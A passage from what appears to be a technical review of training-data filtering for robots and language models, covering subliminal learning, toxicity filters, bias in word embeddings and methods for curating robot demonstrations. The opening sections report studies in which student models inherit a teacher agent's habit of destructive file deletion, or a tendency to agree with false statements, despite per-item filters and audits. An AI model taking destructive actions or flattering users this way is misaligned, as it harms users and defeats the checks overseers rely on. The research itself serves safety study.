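This rise mostly reflects how unstable the training was, and isn't evidence that the auditor made things worse. The whole increase in the average comes from one student, whose score went from 8.8% to 27.8% when the team retrained it without the removed run. Removing one run out of roughly 245 should hardly matter. Before the auditor, the three students had scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so the exact average means little, although all three were clearly above the base model.

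The effect persisted in larger models. With 32 billion parameters, students made a destructive first choice in 22.8% of trials, compared with 6.6% for their base model. When a Llama teacher trained students based on a different model, Qwen, the students averaged 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for their base model, but one of the three scored below the base model. In a more realistic test with real shell commands, the student chose the unsafe option first in only 2 of 26 tasks, which the researchers say they can't distinguish from noise.

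Some results are reassuring. Students mostly obeyed prompts that explicitly prohibited destruction. A teacher that destroyed things only after a trigger phrase did not pass on this habit, though the teacher may have learned it too weakly to pass it on. Students showed the inherited tendency mainly when the instructions left the choice open, as household instructions often do.

### When the selection carries the signal

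How did the habit get through? One possibility is that the filter helped to transmit it. The filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the deleting teacher's runs in the three repetitions, but almost none of the control teachers' runs. The students that lost more data became more destructive:

| Safe runs kept, of 400 | Different tasks left, of 60 | Student's destructive first choices |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 22 | 59.8% |
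| 127 | 38 | 37.8% |
| 245 | 52 | 8.8% |

In an invented example, a teacher handles 100 old files, deleting 90 and archiving ten. The filter correctly removes the 90 deletions and keeps the ten archivings. A more careful teacher archives all 100, and the filter keeps them all. Both filtered datasets contain only harmless items, but a student trained on the first gets a tenth as many examples of the safe choice. The first teacher's habit of deleting files caused this gap, and a filter that judges items one by one can't detect it.

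Choosing which examples a model trains on can be enough to give it a trait, if someone chooses them for that purpose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) used a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues to pick subsets of an existing collection of rated answers, none of which had been written by a biased teacher. Models trained on these subsets still became flatterers or misbehaved in other ways, and the effect carried over to different base models.

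It is uncertain whether an ordinary safety filter does this by accident. Three students are too few to establish a pattern, since chance alone would put them in this order one time in six. Dang and colleagues found a similar relation in eight of ten sets of experiments, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). The relation could also arise because a teacher with a stronger habit both loses more runs to the filter and influences its student more. In the larger models, the habit passed to the students even though the filter kept most of the data, so heavy selection can't be necessary.

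The researchers looked for other carriers of the signal but found none. The teacher had a recognisably terse style, but so did the control teachers, whose students stayed cautious in the several-turn test. The tools in the surviving runs were milder than those in the matched control's runs, so a student that copied them should have become more careful. The researchers conclude that they can't locate the signal, and that the text may contain nothing to locate if training simply moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

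### Checking the whole dataset and its origin

If single items don't reveal the problem, developers can examine the whole dataset. Jürß and Liò turned each answer in a dataset into an embedding, subtracted the average embedding of unbiased models' answers to the same question, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then looked for the topics closest to the result. When they had an unbiased copy of the teacher for comparison, this method found the topic of the bias in 97% of cases, with false alarms in 7%. Without one, it found the topic in 57%, with false alarms in 11%. The test was fairly easy because every answer in a biased dataset came from the biased teacher, and the method doesn't show whether a dataset favours a topic or opposes it.

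Hu and colleagues search for a written instruction that would have made the original model likely to produce the dataset. For number sequences from teachers that loved a particular animal, 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the right one. The method sometimes identified a trait that the student had not acquired, so it can serve as a warning before training.

Madl found that a tendency to agree with false statements passed from teacher to student, and none of the four audits he tried detected it. He recommends controlling where training data come from, because the problem may not be visible in the finished model. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student in ambiguous situations. A developer who tests only the filtered data would miss the tendency Madl found, but testing the teacher would have revealed it.

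### How much of this applies to physical robots

No published work appears to demonstrate any of these effects on a physical robot. The undecidability proof holds for any computer, including a robot's, but the robot in Englert and colleagues' railway example is imaginary. The experiments on scattered evidence used language models, and those on subliminal learning used language models, software agents and vision-language models. The vision-language models come closest to robots, because the vision-language-action models that control robots build on them.

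The risk probably depends on who provides the demonstrations. A person who steers a robot shares no parameters with its policy, so the mathematical explanation for subliminal learning doesn't apply. Human operators can still pass on habits, but they do so through movements that are at least present in the recordings.

The situation is different when a robot learns from the runs of a trained policy, as π∗0.6 partly did. Suppose a company has a policy that moves too fast near people. It keeps only the runs in which nobody was nearby and trains a new policy on them, starting from the same base model. This closely resembles the experiment with the deleting teacher, except that the training data contains joint movements instead of tool calls. It is unknown whether the habit would pass through joint movements, and the results on LoRA suggest that this may depend on how the company trains the new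 policy.

A robotics group could test this with the same kind of control. It would train one policy on the filtered runs of a hasty robot and another on matching runs of a careful one, then measure how fast each policy moves the robot when a dummy stands beside the table. The group would need more than three repetitions, because the students of the deleting teacher differed so much.

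## What impoverishment is, and how it is measured

The case for filtering also assumes that removing harmful items has few drawbacks. Scherer (2016) questioned this in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, a post for the Future of Life Institute published days after Microsoft took Tay offline. Scherer wrote that restraining a system so that it can't learn bad things "might also prevent it from learning good things". The post gave this as one of several reasons for not being too hard on the designers of learning systems, but offered no evidence for it. There is now a fair amount of evidence, nearly all of it from language models.

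### Four kinds of loss

Impoverishment is the loss of useful variety or knowledge in the learned behaviour when a filter removes data. A robot can lose four different things:

- Useful items close to the target. A filter against burns may also remove recordings of people draining pasta, so the robot can't cook it.
- Knowledge of danger. A robot whose training data never showed or described a cut may not treat a knife as a hazard and may handle it like a spoon.
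- The speech and habits of some groups. Many cooks in Bengal cut vegetables on a boti, a curved blade that stands upright on a board on the floor. A judge model used to worktops and chopping boards might flag every such recording as an exposed blade, and the robot would then be of little use in those kitchens.
- Variety of action, including recovery from mistakes. If a filter discards every recording in which a cup falls, the robot never learns to pick one up from the floor.

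A single test won't find all four. A robot can have a full range of grasps and still misunderstand anyone who speaks a dialect that the filter removed.

### Coverage, success and entropy

Coverage is the simplest measure. Developers list the situations that the robot should handle and calculate the share that have at least, say, ten recordings. If 90 of 100 combinations of object and room have enough recordings before filtering and 70 do afterwards, coverage has fallen from 90% to 70%. The result depends on the list, because losing recordings of an unlisted situation doesn't lower coverage.

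Success on unfamiliar tasks is closer to what users care about, but measuring it requires training policies. A fair test needs three: one trained on all the data, one on the filtered data, and one on a random sample the same size as the filtered data. Suppose they succeed on 80%, 60% and 76% of unfamiliar tasks, respectively. The policy trained on filtered data then does 20 percentage points worse than the one trained on all the data, with 4 points due to having less data and 16 due to the filter's choice of what to remove.

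Entropy measures variety in the data itself. If a share p_i of the demonstrations uses grasp i, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and 2^H is the number of equally common grasps that would give the same entropy. Take 100 demonstrations of picking up a mug, in which people used four grasps 50, 25, 15 and 10 times. The four terms of the sum are 0.50, 0.50, 0.41 and 0.33, which gives 1.74 bits.

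| Dataset | Demonstrations | Entropy | Equally common grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four grasps | 100 | 1.74 bits | 3.3 |
| Without the two rare grasps | 75 | 0.92 bits | 1.9 |
| Ten demonstrations of each grasp | 40 | 2.00 bits | 4.0 |

Removing the two rare grasps removes a quarter of the demonstrations but over 40% of the variety. A random cut of the same size would hardly change the entropy. Entropy can be misleading, though. In the last row it rises even though 60% of the data was removed, because it depends only on how evenly the demonstrations are spread across grasps. It would also rise if someone added a fifth grasp that always dropped the mug.

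### Measuring variety without categories

In this example somebody had to sort the demonstrations into four grasps first. Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, avoid the sorting by comparing whole recordings. Their method, FAKTUAL, is "model-free" in the sense that it needs neither a trained policy nor trials on a robot:

1. An image encoder computes an embedding of each camera frame, and the software adds the robot's state and action at that moment. Each demonstration becomes a path through a space with many dimensions.
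2. The software computes the path's signature, a series of integrals along it. Early terms describe the rough shape and later terms the detail. The signature doesn't depend on how fast the path is travelled.
3. From the signatures, it calculates a similarity for every pair of the n demonstrations. This is 1 for identical paths and close to 0 for very different ones.
4. It puts the similarities into a table K, divides by n and computes the eigenvalues λ_i. These are never negative and add up to one, so they can play the part of the shares p_i.
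5. The entropy is then

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

and e^H is the effective number of different demonstrations.

Two demonstrations with similarity s have the eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. They count as two if s is 0, as about 1.75 if s is 0.5, and as one if s is 1. If demonstrations with the same mug grasp had similarity 1 and those with different grasps had similarity 0, the eigenvalues would be 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and the method would return the same 3.3 as the count by hand.

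In simulated tasks, this entropy correlated strongly with the success of policies trained on different subsets of the data (r between 0.74 and 1.00). Part of this correlation is expected, because larger subsets usually have higher entropy and also provide more training data. The measure also misses some kinds of variation. The team recorded demonstrations of one task under five kinds of lighting, and the method did not distinguish between them. Because the signature does not include speed, a slow and a fast hand-over of a knife along the same path might count as the same demonstration, unless the recorded actions reveal the speed.

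All the demonstrations in these experiments were successful. Sirigiri and colleagues caution that selecting for diversity could favour strange and harmful movements if the data contained any. They think a complete measure would also include the quality of the demonstrations and their density, meaning how many similar examples surround each behaviour. On harder tasks with few demonstrations, the most diverse selection sometimes did worse than a random one.

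### Awareness or blindness

People disagree about when a measured loss is worth accepting. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan made the best-known case against removing things from what a machine learns in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016). *Science* published the work in April 2017 under a title without the word "necessarily".

They studied embeddings of single words, which a program called GloVe had calculated from 840 billion tokens of web text. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar embeddings. To test what a word w is associated with, the researchers compared its average similarity to two sets of words, A and B:

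$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, and musical instruments were closer than weapons were. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of its US workers who were women.

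The argument that they drew from these results goes like this:

1. A machine learns what words mean from how people use them.
2. That use reflects harmless preferences, facts about society and prejudices, and the machine learns them all in the same way.
3. Nothing in the statistics marks an association as a prejudice. That is a moral judgement, which differs between cultures and changes over time.
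4. A method that removes associations therefore also removes information.
5. It is better to let the machine learn them and to control how it acts on them, much as people can learn not to act on their prejudices.

They summed this up as "awareness is better than blindness". The link between "nurse" and "woman" is harmful when a program ranks job applicants, but a historian needs it to work out who did which jobs in the past. A robot needs some unpleasant associations too. A filter that removed every text about injuries would weaken the link between "knife" and "wound".

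Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, were more optimistic about removing bias. They found that gender bias lies largely along one direction in the word embedding, and that words that are gendered by definition can be separated from words that should be neutral. An engineer could then correct "programmer" without changing "mother". Bryson (2016) replied in a blog post that someone has to choose what to change the language to, and asked whether people want technology companies to set such norms.

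Step 4 is open to a different objection. In a comment on Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, the language researcher Hal Daumé pointed out that "male" may correlate with "doctor" without being part of its meaning. If so, removing the correlation leaves the meaning intact. Bryson answered that it might be going too far to say that all bias is meaning. Even if the correlation isn't part of the word's meaning, it is still information about the world. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also accepted some selection, advising developers to choose training text with as little prejudice as possible.

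Some information, however, isn't worth the harm it can do. Let V be the value of a piece of information to the robot's work, H the harm it could cause, and q the probability that the controls on the robot's actions fail. The information is worth keeping only if V > qH. For the fact that knives cut people, V is large and H is small, because everyone knows it already. For instructions on making a virus more infectious, V is close to zero in a household robot and H is enormous, so qH exceeds V even when q is tiny.

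In 2016, the controls in step 5 were a proposal for future research. Written rules such as AutoRT's constitution now serve roughly the same purpose, but AutoRT's check missed nearly half of the bad tasks, so q is not zero.

### What toxicity filters cost language models

The most detailed evidence on the drawbacks of filtering comes from attempts to stop language models from producing insults and hate speech. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and again on three filtered versions, each without the pages that Perspective scored above a certain toxicity level. The second column of figures gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic. The last two columns show how much worse the model became at predicting text.

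| Removed pages scoring above | Pages kept | Toxic after a harmless prompt | Added error on least toxic pages | Added error on most toxic pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 100% | 44% | – | – |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 1% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 7% | 34% |

Only about 0.6% of C4's pages have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, the point at which a page is as likely to be toxic as not. The strictest filter discarded 78% of the pages, so almost all of those it removed were probably harmless. The model trained on the remaining pages predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The two milder filters reduced performance on harmless text only slightly and achieved most of the reduction in toxicity. The comparison didn't include a randomly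 reduced dataset, so it doesn't separate the effect of having less text from the effect of which text was missing.

Strict filtering also made the model's internal representations less useful for recognising toxic text. A toxicity detector built on them had an F1 score of 0.73, which was 0.05 lower than with the unfiltered model. Adding an output filter to the unfiltered model cut toxic continuations of harmless prompts to 5%, a lower rate than any data filter achieved alone. This favours keeping toxic text in the training data and filtering the output, at least where the developer runs the model and nobody else can switch the output filter off.

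The losses were also uneven. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, but filtering increased the error more for sentences about actresses. The unfiltered model also predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, but filtering increased the error more for text about Hispanic Americans than for any other ethnic group in the test. To find such differences, developers have to measure the added error for each group separately.

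Welbl and colleagues proved that an output filter which accepts at least a share ε of a model's texts can't raise the average error per token by more than −(ln ε)/n, where n is the length of the text. With ε = 25% and n = 100, the limit is about 0.014, even if the filter blocks every text that mentions a woman. A large gap in average error between groups is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small gap doesn't rule it out.

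In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found larger gaps with methods that developers apply after pretraining. They measured perplexity, which converts prediction error into a number of equally likely next words, much as 2^H converts entropy into a number of equally common grasps. One method, which steered GPT-2 away from text that a classifier labelled toxic, raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on White-aligned English from about three to almost 400.

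The researchers traced this to the labels. Raters often mistake African American English for toxic language, and many toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity. They also mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot released after Tay, which could talk about Christianity but not Islam.

Newer tools still show this bias. In a sample of sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found in 2026 that the C4 word list flagged 99.3% of those about Central Americans. Llama Guard, a model that companies use to screen conversations after training, flagged 95.9% of them, compared with 26.2% for other regions. A figure so close to 100% may come from a few unusual kinds of page. But if the pattern holds more widely, a group can disappear from the training data and then from the model's answers.

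### Quality filters and toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each and compared toxicity filters with quality filters. Removing toxic pages made models less toxic, but also worse at answering questions in new subject areas and at recognising toxic text. Removing low-quality pages made models better at most tasks, even with less data, but also made them more toxic. One likely reason is that toxic text can be well written. In one of the datasets, books were the most toxic source and also among the best written.

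Newer work also finds that selecting text for quality can help. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion selected tokens did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on randomly chosen text. But poor text may do less damage than developers assume. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes pretraining as "surprisingly resilient" to it, although one widely used pipeline keeps only 2.1% of the original data.

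In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic text can be useful in training. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, with the posts making up as much as 25% of the data. They then steered the finished models, shifting some of their internal activations away from the direction that represents toxicity as the models generated text.

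They suspected that this works better on models that know toxicity well. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so concepts must share directions. If v_i is the direction of concept i, scaled to length one, its entanglement is

$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Suppressing a strongly entangled concept also disturbs the concepts it is entangled with. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare concept became less entangled as its share of the data grew.

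The larger models behaved as the researchers had hoped, with the best results at around 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and the two columns come from different sets of prompts:

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
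| C4 only | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic on both sets of prompts, with almost no increase in prediction error. In the last two rows, where prediction error is similar, the 4chan model was much less toxic on one set and slightly more toxic on the other. The benefit also depended on the kind of later training. Training on people's preferences between answers worked much better on the 4chan model, but ordinary training on good examples brought only a small improvement.

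Without any of these controls, the 4chan model was more toxic, so this approach is risky for a model whose weights anyone can download and change. The 4chan models also trained on more text in total, and Li and colleagues regard 10% as the best share only for models and datasets this small. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that removing harmful text can make harmful behaviour harder to control later.

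### Why some filters cost so little

Other filters did hardly any damage. O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, and their models kept their general scores. Rathi and Radford removed medicine with only a slight loss in biology and none in other subjects. These filters differ from the toxicity filters in two ways.

The word list against dangerous biology had a narrower target than the strictest toxicity filter. It removed about 8% of the documents, on a few specialised topics, while the toxicity filter removed 78% of the pages, on every topic. But breadth alone can't explain their different effects, because Welbl's mildest filter removed only 15% of the pages and still made the model much worse at predicting toxic text, which it would need to understand in order to recognise it.

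Medical text was also easier to separate from other text than toxic text is. A model trained without medicine can recognise medical words because they are unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of such models, and these classifiers distinguished medical words from other words almost as well as classifiers trained on an unfiltered model. Toxic text consists mostly of ordinary words, which a model trained without toxic text still learns from harmless pages. Insults are therefore not unfamiliar to it, and it could have learned to distinguish them from harmless text only by seeing examples of insults.

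Filtering out careless handling seems more like filtering out toxicity than filtering out medicine, though nobody appears to have tested this distinction on robots. A robot trained without recordings of surgery might find an operating theatre unfamiliar and stop, but one trained without careless knife work has still seen thousands of images of knives, hands and kitchens, so it would find nothing unfamiliar in a blade moving towards someone's fingers. Developers could check for this loss by giving a hazard test such as ASIMOV-2.0 to two copies of the same model, one trained on the filtered data and the other on a random sample of the unfiltered data of the same size.

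## What happens when robot demonstrations are filtered

Several research groups have removed demonstrations from a robot's training data, trained a new policy on the rest and measured how well it worked. They were trying to remove clumsy, failed or redundant demonstrations rather than harmful ones, but their experiments are probably the closest evidence from robots on what a safety filter would do.

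The drawbacks of filtering in these experiments should carry over fairly well to safety filtering, because removing demonstrations also removes their variety, whatever the reason for removing them. Some of the methods also trace a robot's behaviour back to the demonstrations that led to it, which would be useful in a safety filter too. The experiments don't show that filtering makes a robot safer, because they measured only whether it completed its task. A robot that knocks over a glass on its way to a drawer still counts as successful if it opens the drawer.

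### An early case: recordings of nothing

One early filter more than doubled a robot's success rate. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) used 3,000 recordings of a robot arm learning by trial and error at a desk. Paid annotators described each recording as a command, such as "open the left drawer". The team dropped the recordings that annotators had labelled "do nothing" or could not make out, which left about 1,600. The robot then completed 33 of 50 test commands, compared with 13 when the team kept all the recordings.

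This robot planned its own movements instead of copying the recordings, guided by a classifier that judged from two images whether the robot had carried out an instruction. The empty recordings harmed the classifier because nearly half of its examples had vague labels, which made the rarer commands harder to learn. In simulation, where about a fifth of the episodes completed no task, the method still worked without the filter. The experiment is good evidence for removing uninformative labels, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of removing bad movements.

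### Estimating the effect of one demonstration

Most demonstrations complete their task, but it is hard to find the ones that make the policy worse. Retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn would take too long. An influence function estimates the effect of removing each demonstration, using a policy trained only once.

Let θ be the policy's parameters after training on n demonstrations, ℓ(ξ) the training loss on demonstration ξ, and J the policy's expected score in use. If training gave ξ slightly more weight, the parameters would shift in the direction −H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ). The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the training loss and describes how firmly the data as a whole hold the parameters in place. Per unit of added weight, J then changes by

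$$\Psi(\xi) = -\nabla J^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\xi)$$

Leaving out a demonstration ξ removes a weight of 1/n, so it changes J by about −Ψ(ξ)/n. A demonstration with a negative Ψ makes the policy worse.

For example, suppose a policy has a single parameter, the distance from the table edge at which the robot puts down a cup, and training sets it to the average of ten demonstrations. The cup is 10 cm from the edge in nine of them and right at the edge in one, so the policy learns 9 cm. Without the demonstration at the edge, it would learn 10 cm. The influence function estimates a shift of (9 − 0)/10 = 0.9 cm, which gives 9.9 cm without retraining.

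The estimate becomes less accurate when a filter removes many demonstrations at once. If five of the ten cups stood at the edge, the average would be 5 cm. Adding up the five separate estimates gives 7.5 cm for a policy trained without them, but the correct value is 10 cm.

### CUPID: scoring demonstrations by the robot's trials

For a robot, J is hard to differentiate because it depends on how the world reacts to the robot's actions, and nobody has a formula for that. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, avoided the problem with a standard result from reinforcement learning, which needs only a record of what the robot did and how each trial ended. Their method has these steps:

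1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the robot for m trials, and give each trial a return R of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The team used 100 trials in simulation and 25 on a real arm.
3. For every action in a trial, estimate how much each step of each demonstration made that action more or less likely. This is an influence function with the action's log-probability in place of J.
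4. Add up these influences I for each demonstration, counting them as positive in successful trials and negative in failed ones:

$$\hat\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{R_i}{T} \sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

5. Remove the k demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add the k with the highest scores from a new batch, and train again.

Here τ_i is the i-th trial, T is the number of steps in a run, s is a situation, and a is the action taken in it. A demonstration scores well if training on it made the robot's actions in successful trials more likely or its actions in failed trials less likely.

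Scoring a full dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy, even with heavy approximation. The team mostly used diffusion policies, which start from a random movement and remove its noise step by step. These policies don't give the probability of an action. Using the training loss in place of that probability worked poorly, so the team switched to a substitute that other researchers had found more accurate for diffusion models.

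In simulation, the effect of removing data depended on the task, although each task had 300 demonstrations from operators of mixed skill. For lifting a cube, about 15% of the data was enough for the best result. For fitting a square nut onto a rod, removing almost any demonstration lowered success. The clearest gain came on the hardest task, passing a hammer between two arms. A policy trained on fewer than a third of the demonstrations, selected by a version of CUPID that also scored their quality, beat the published diffusion policy. CUPID ranks the data but can't determine how much of it to remove, so a developer still has to try several values of k.

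### When the better-looking demonstrations are worse

Agia and colleagues also compared CUPID with simpler quality scores, and report that these sometimes did worse than choosing demonstrations at random. Two of their tasks on a real robot arm show how a sensible rule can fail.

In the first task, the robot had to tuck a box under a shelf. The operator slid the box into place in 80 demonstrations, and in another 40 first lifted it into a better position. The test box had its weight distributed differently, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the data always slid the box and always failed. The policy trained on data curated with CUPID lifted the box more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

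DemInf, a method by Hejna and colleagues, did not help here. It needs no trials and scores demonstrations by the mutual information between situations S and actions A:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

The first term is the entropy of the actions overall, and the second is the entropy that remains once the situation is known. The score is high if the actions vary between situations but are predictable within each. Suppose a cup is on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half. Operators who always reach towards the cup produce one bit of mutual information, while operators who reach left or right at random produce none. The score is a reasonable measure of consistency, but sliding was smoother and more predictable than lifting, so DemInf rated the lifting demonstrations lower and the new policy kept sliding.

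Demo-SCORE, by Annie Chen and colleagues, trains a classifier to tell situations in successful trials from those in failed ones, then keeps the demonstrations that resemble the successful trials. It couldn't work on the box task because there were no successful trials to learn from.

The second task was to pull a book from a shelf. If another book lay on top, the robot had to pull vertically so that the upper book didn't fall. The training data contained equal numbers of horizontal and vertical pulls, but not against every background:

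| | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Book with another on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

The policy learned to associate white with the horizontal pull and often dropped the upper book. In tests with a white background, it succeeded in 11 of 25 trials. After CUPID removed half of the data, the policy succeeded in 21 of 25. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 27% to 63% and 65% to 94%. They don't overlap, but they don't account for random variation in training the policies. Demo-SCORE apparently linked the failures to the upper book because the book was present whenever the robot failed.

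This result is the most interesting one for a safety filter. All 120 demonstrations were successful and sensible, so a filter that judged them one at a time would have kept them all, however well it understood them. The problem was the proportions of the different kinds of demonstration. CUPID could find it because its scores depend on what the trained robot does. If a robot kept dropping cups because its operators had always placed them near the table edge, CUPID might find that cause too.

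Quality rules did help when the problem was poor demonstrations. In a third task, tying a rope in a figure of eight, some of the 160 demonstrations were hesitant or contained failed attempts. CUPID raised the success rate by 38% on average, and adding a quality score raised it further.

The curated data also improved π0, a large vision-language-action model. Its earlier training on many other tasks had not taught it to ignore poor demonstrations during fine-tuning. Developers may therefore be able to score demonstrations with a small policy, which takes less computing, and use the scores to choose training data for a large one. However, π0 trained on the curated data did no better than the small policies for which the team had selected that data.

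### Comparing demonstrations with a few good examples

Real trials take time, and they are dangerous if the failures are. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, mostly replaced them with 10 to 20 successful demonstrations, the validation set V. Each step of a training demonstration gets the score

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a') \in V} \; g(s',a') \cdot g(s,a)$$

where g is the gradient of the action's log-probability, scaled to length one. The score is close to one if training on the step would change the policy in the same way as training on some step of a good demonstration. This is an influence function without the matrix H, which is hard to compute for a large model. The method then averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages.

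Lee and colleagues also tried selecting single steps instead of whole demonstrations. This method favoured moments of grasping, discarded many reaching movements and alternative strategies, and produced a worse policy. A safety filter that removes single dangerous moments would lose much less coverage than one that keeps only the best moments, but developers should still check which kinds of movement it removes.

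The main tests used a mixture of successful and failed demonstrations. The best competing method in each test selected demonstrations that resembled the validation set in their images, actions or motion.

| | Can into bin (simulation) | Grasping a banana (real arm) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful and failed demonstrations | 100 and 100 | 60 and 40 |
| Kept steps that came from successes | 99.4% | 83.6% |
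| The same for the best rival | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Success of the new policy | 99.2% | 86.7% |
| Success with the best rival | 76.0% | 56.7% |

These gains are large, but the task was partly artificial because the researchers already knew which demonstrations had failed. A rule on the success flag would have removed all of them. The researchers also set the number of demonstrations the method would keep. The experiment shows that a few good examples can replace missing flags, which is useful for data from many sources. In a sample of 200 pen-handling episodes from DROID, recorded in many different places, the method again separated successes from failures better than the other methods tested.

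A failed demonstration can contain useful movements, and a successful one can be useful for a different task. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot to pick up a banana using only demonstrations with a peach, a mango, a snack and some gum. Training on the half that scored highest against ten banana demonstrations gave a success rate of 93.3%, well above the rate from training on all 80. The best data for a task may therefore be a small part of a varied collection, and the demonstrations left out may be the best data for another task.

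Of these methods, this one comes closest to a safety filter. Developers could use recordings of safe hand-overs as the validation set, without defining safety in words. They could also supply bad examples. In a cabinet-opening task, the team used the robot's own 5 successes and 15 failures, subtracted the score for resemblance to the failures, and got a better policy than by training on all the data.

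The error rate is a concern, though. If the banana recordings were about equally long, around ten of the 40 failures stayed in the training data. Leaving in that many dangerous demonstrations would be far more serious.

### When variety wins and when quality does

FAKTUAL, which measures variety by the entropy of the demonstrations' paths, selects the most diverse subset and ignores quality. Sirigiri and colleagues compared such subsets with random ones of the same size. In the table, "expert" means that one experienced operator recorded all the data, and "mixed" means that six operators of varying skill did:

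| Task | Operators | Demonstrations kept | Random | Most diverse | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can into bin | expert | 120 | 86% | 95% | 90% |
| Nut onto rod | expert | 60 | 55% | 47% | 77% |
| Nut onto rod | expert | 150 | 75% | 79% | 77% |
| Passing a hammer | mixed | 180 | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| Passing a hammer | mixed | 240 | 16% | 20% | 17% |

Selecting for diversity helped on the easy task, but it helped on the harder ones only when enough demonstrations remained. The researchers' explanation is that a robot needs several similar examples to learn a precise movement, and a small subset chosen for diversity may contain only one example of each movement. The differences of a few percentage points are uncertain because each figure is an average over three training runs.

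Sirigiri and colleagues compared FAKTUAL with other methods on data of mixed quality. It generally beat random selection but did worse than most methods that used trials or judged quality. Clumsy demonstrations are often unusual, so selecting for variety tends to keep them. When all the operators are good, removing poor demonstrations helps less and balance matters more. In one dataset from a real robot arm, most of the markers lay to the robot's left, and FAKTUAL selected a subset with more even positions. In three of four real tasks, training on its subset worked better than training on the full dataset. FAKTUAL also needs much less computation than CUPID.

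Some kinds of variety in demonstrations help a robot learn, while others hinder it. In a 2025 study summarised by Sirigiri and colleagues, Shi and colleagues found that adding different tasks improved a robot more than adding demonstrations of the same tasks. They also found that data from other types of robot were not strictly necessary for moving a policy to a new robot. Differences in the paths operators took through space improved the policy, but differences in the speed of the same movement made it worse.

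The last finding implies a safety risk. A developer might reasonably remove slow demonstrations to make the speed consistent, but this would also remove the demonstrations that teach caution, in which some operators are slow because someone is standing nearby. Only a semantic filter could tell these from demonstrations that are slow out of habit.

### CuraEval: the same rules under controlled conditions

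In these studies, the inventors of a method usually tested it under conditions they chose themselves. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of selection in one framework, CuraEval. They used simulated tasks, each with 300 successful demonstrations from six operators at three skill levels. For each selection rule, they trained policies on the 25%, 50% or 75% of demonstrations it kept, and compared them with policies trained on a random subset of the same size and with policies trained on all the data. They trained every policy on a given task for the same number of steps. The main experiments took 267 training runs and 44,100 test episodes.

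The table shows success rates for fitting the nut onto the rod with a diffusion policy. Training on all the data gave 79.7%.

| What the rule keeps | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| The shortest | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Those with the least jerk | – | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Those with the lowest velocity score | – | 72.8% | 82.4% |
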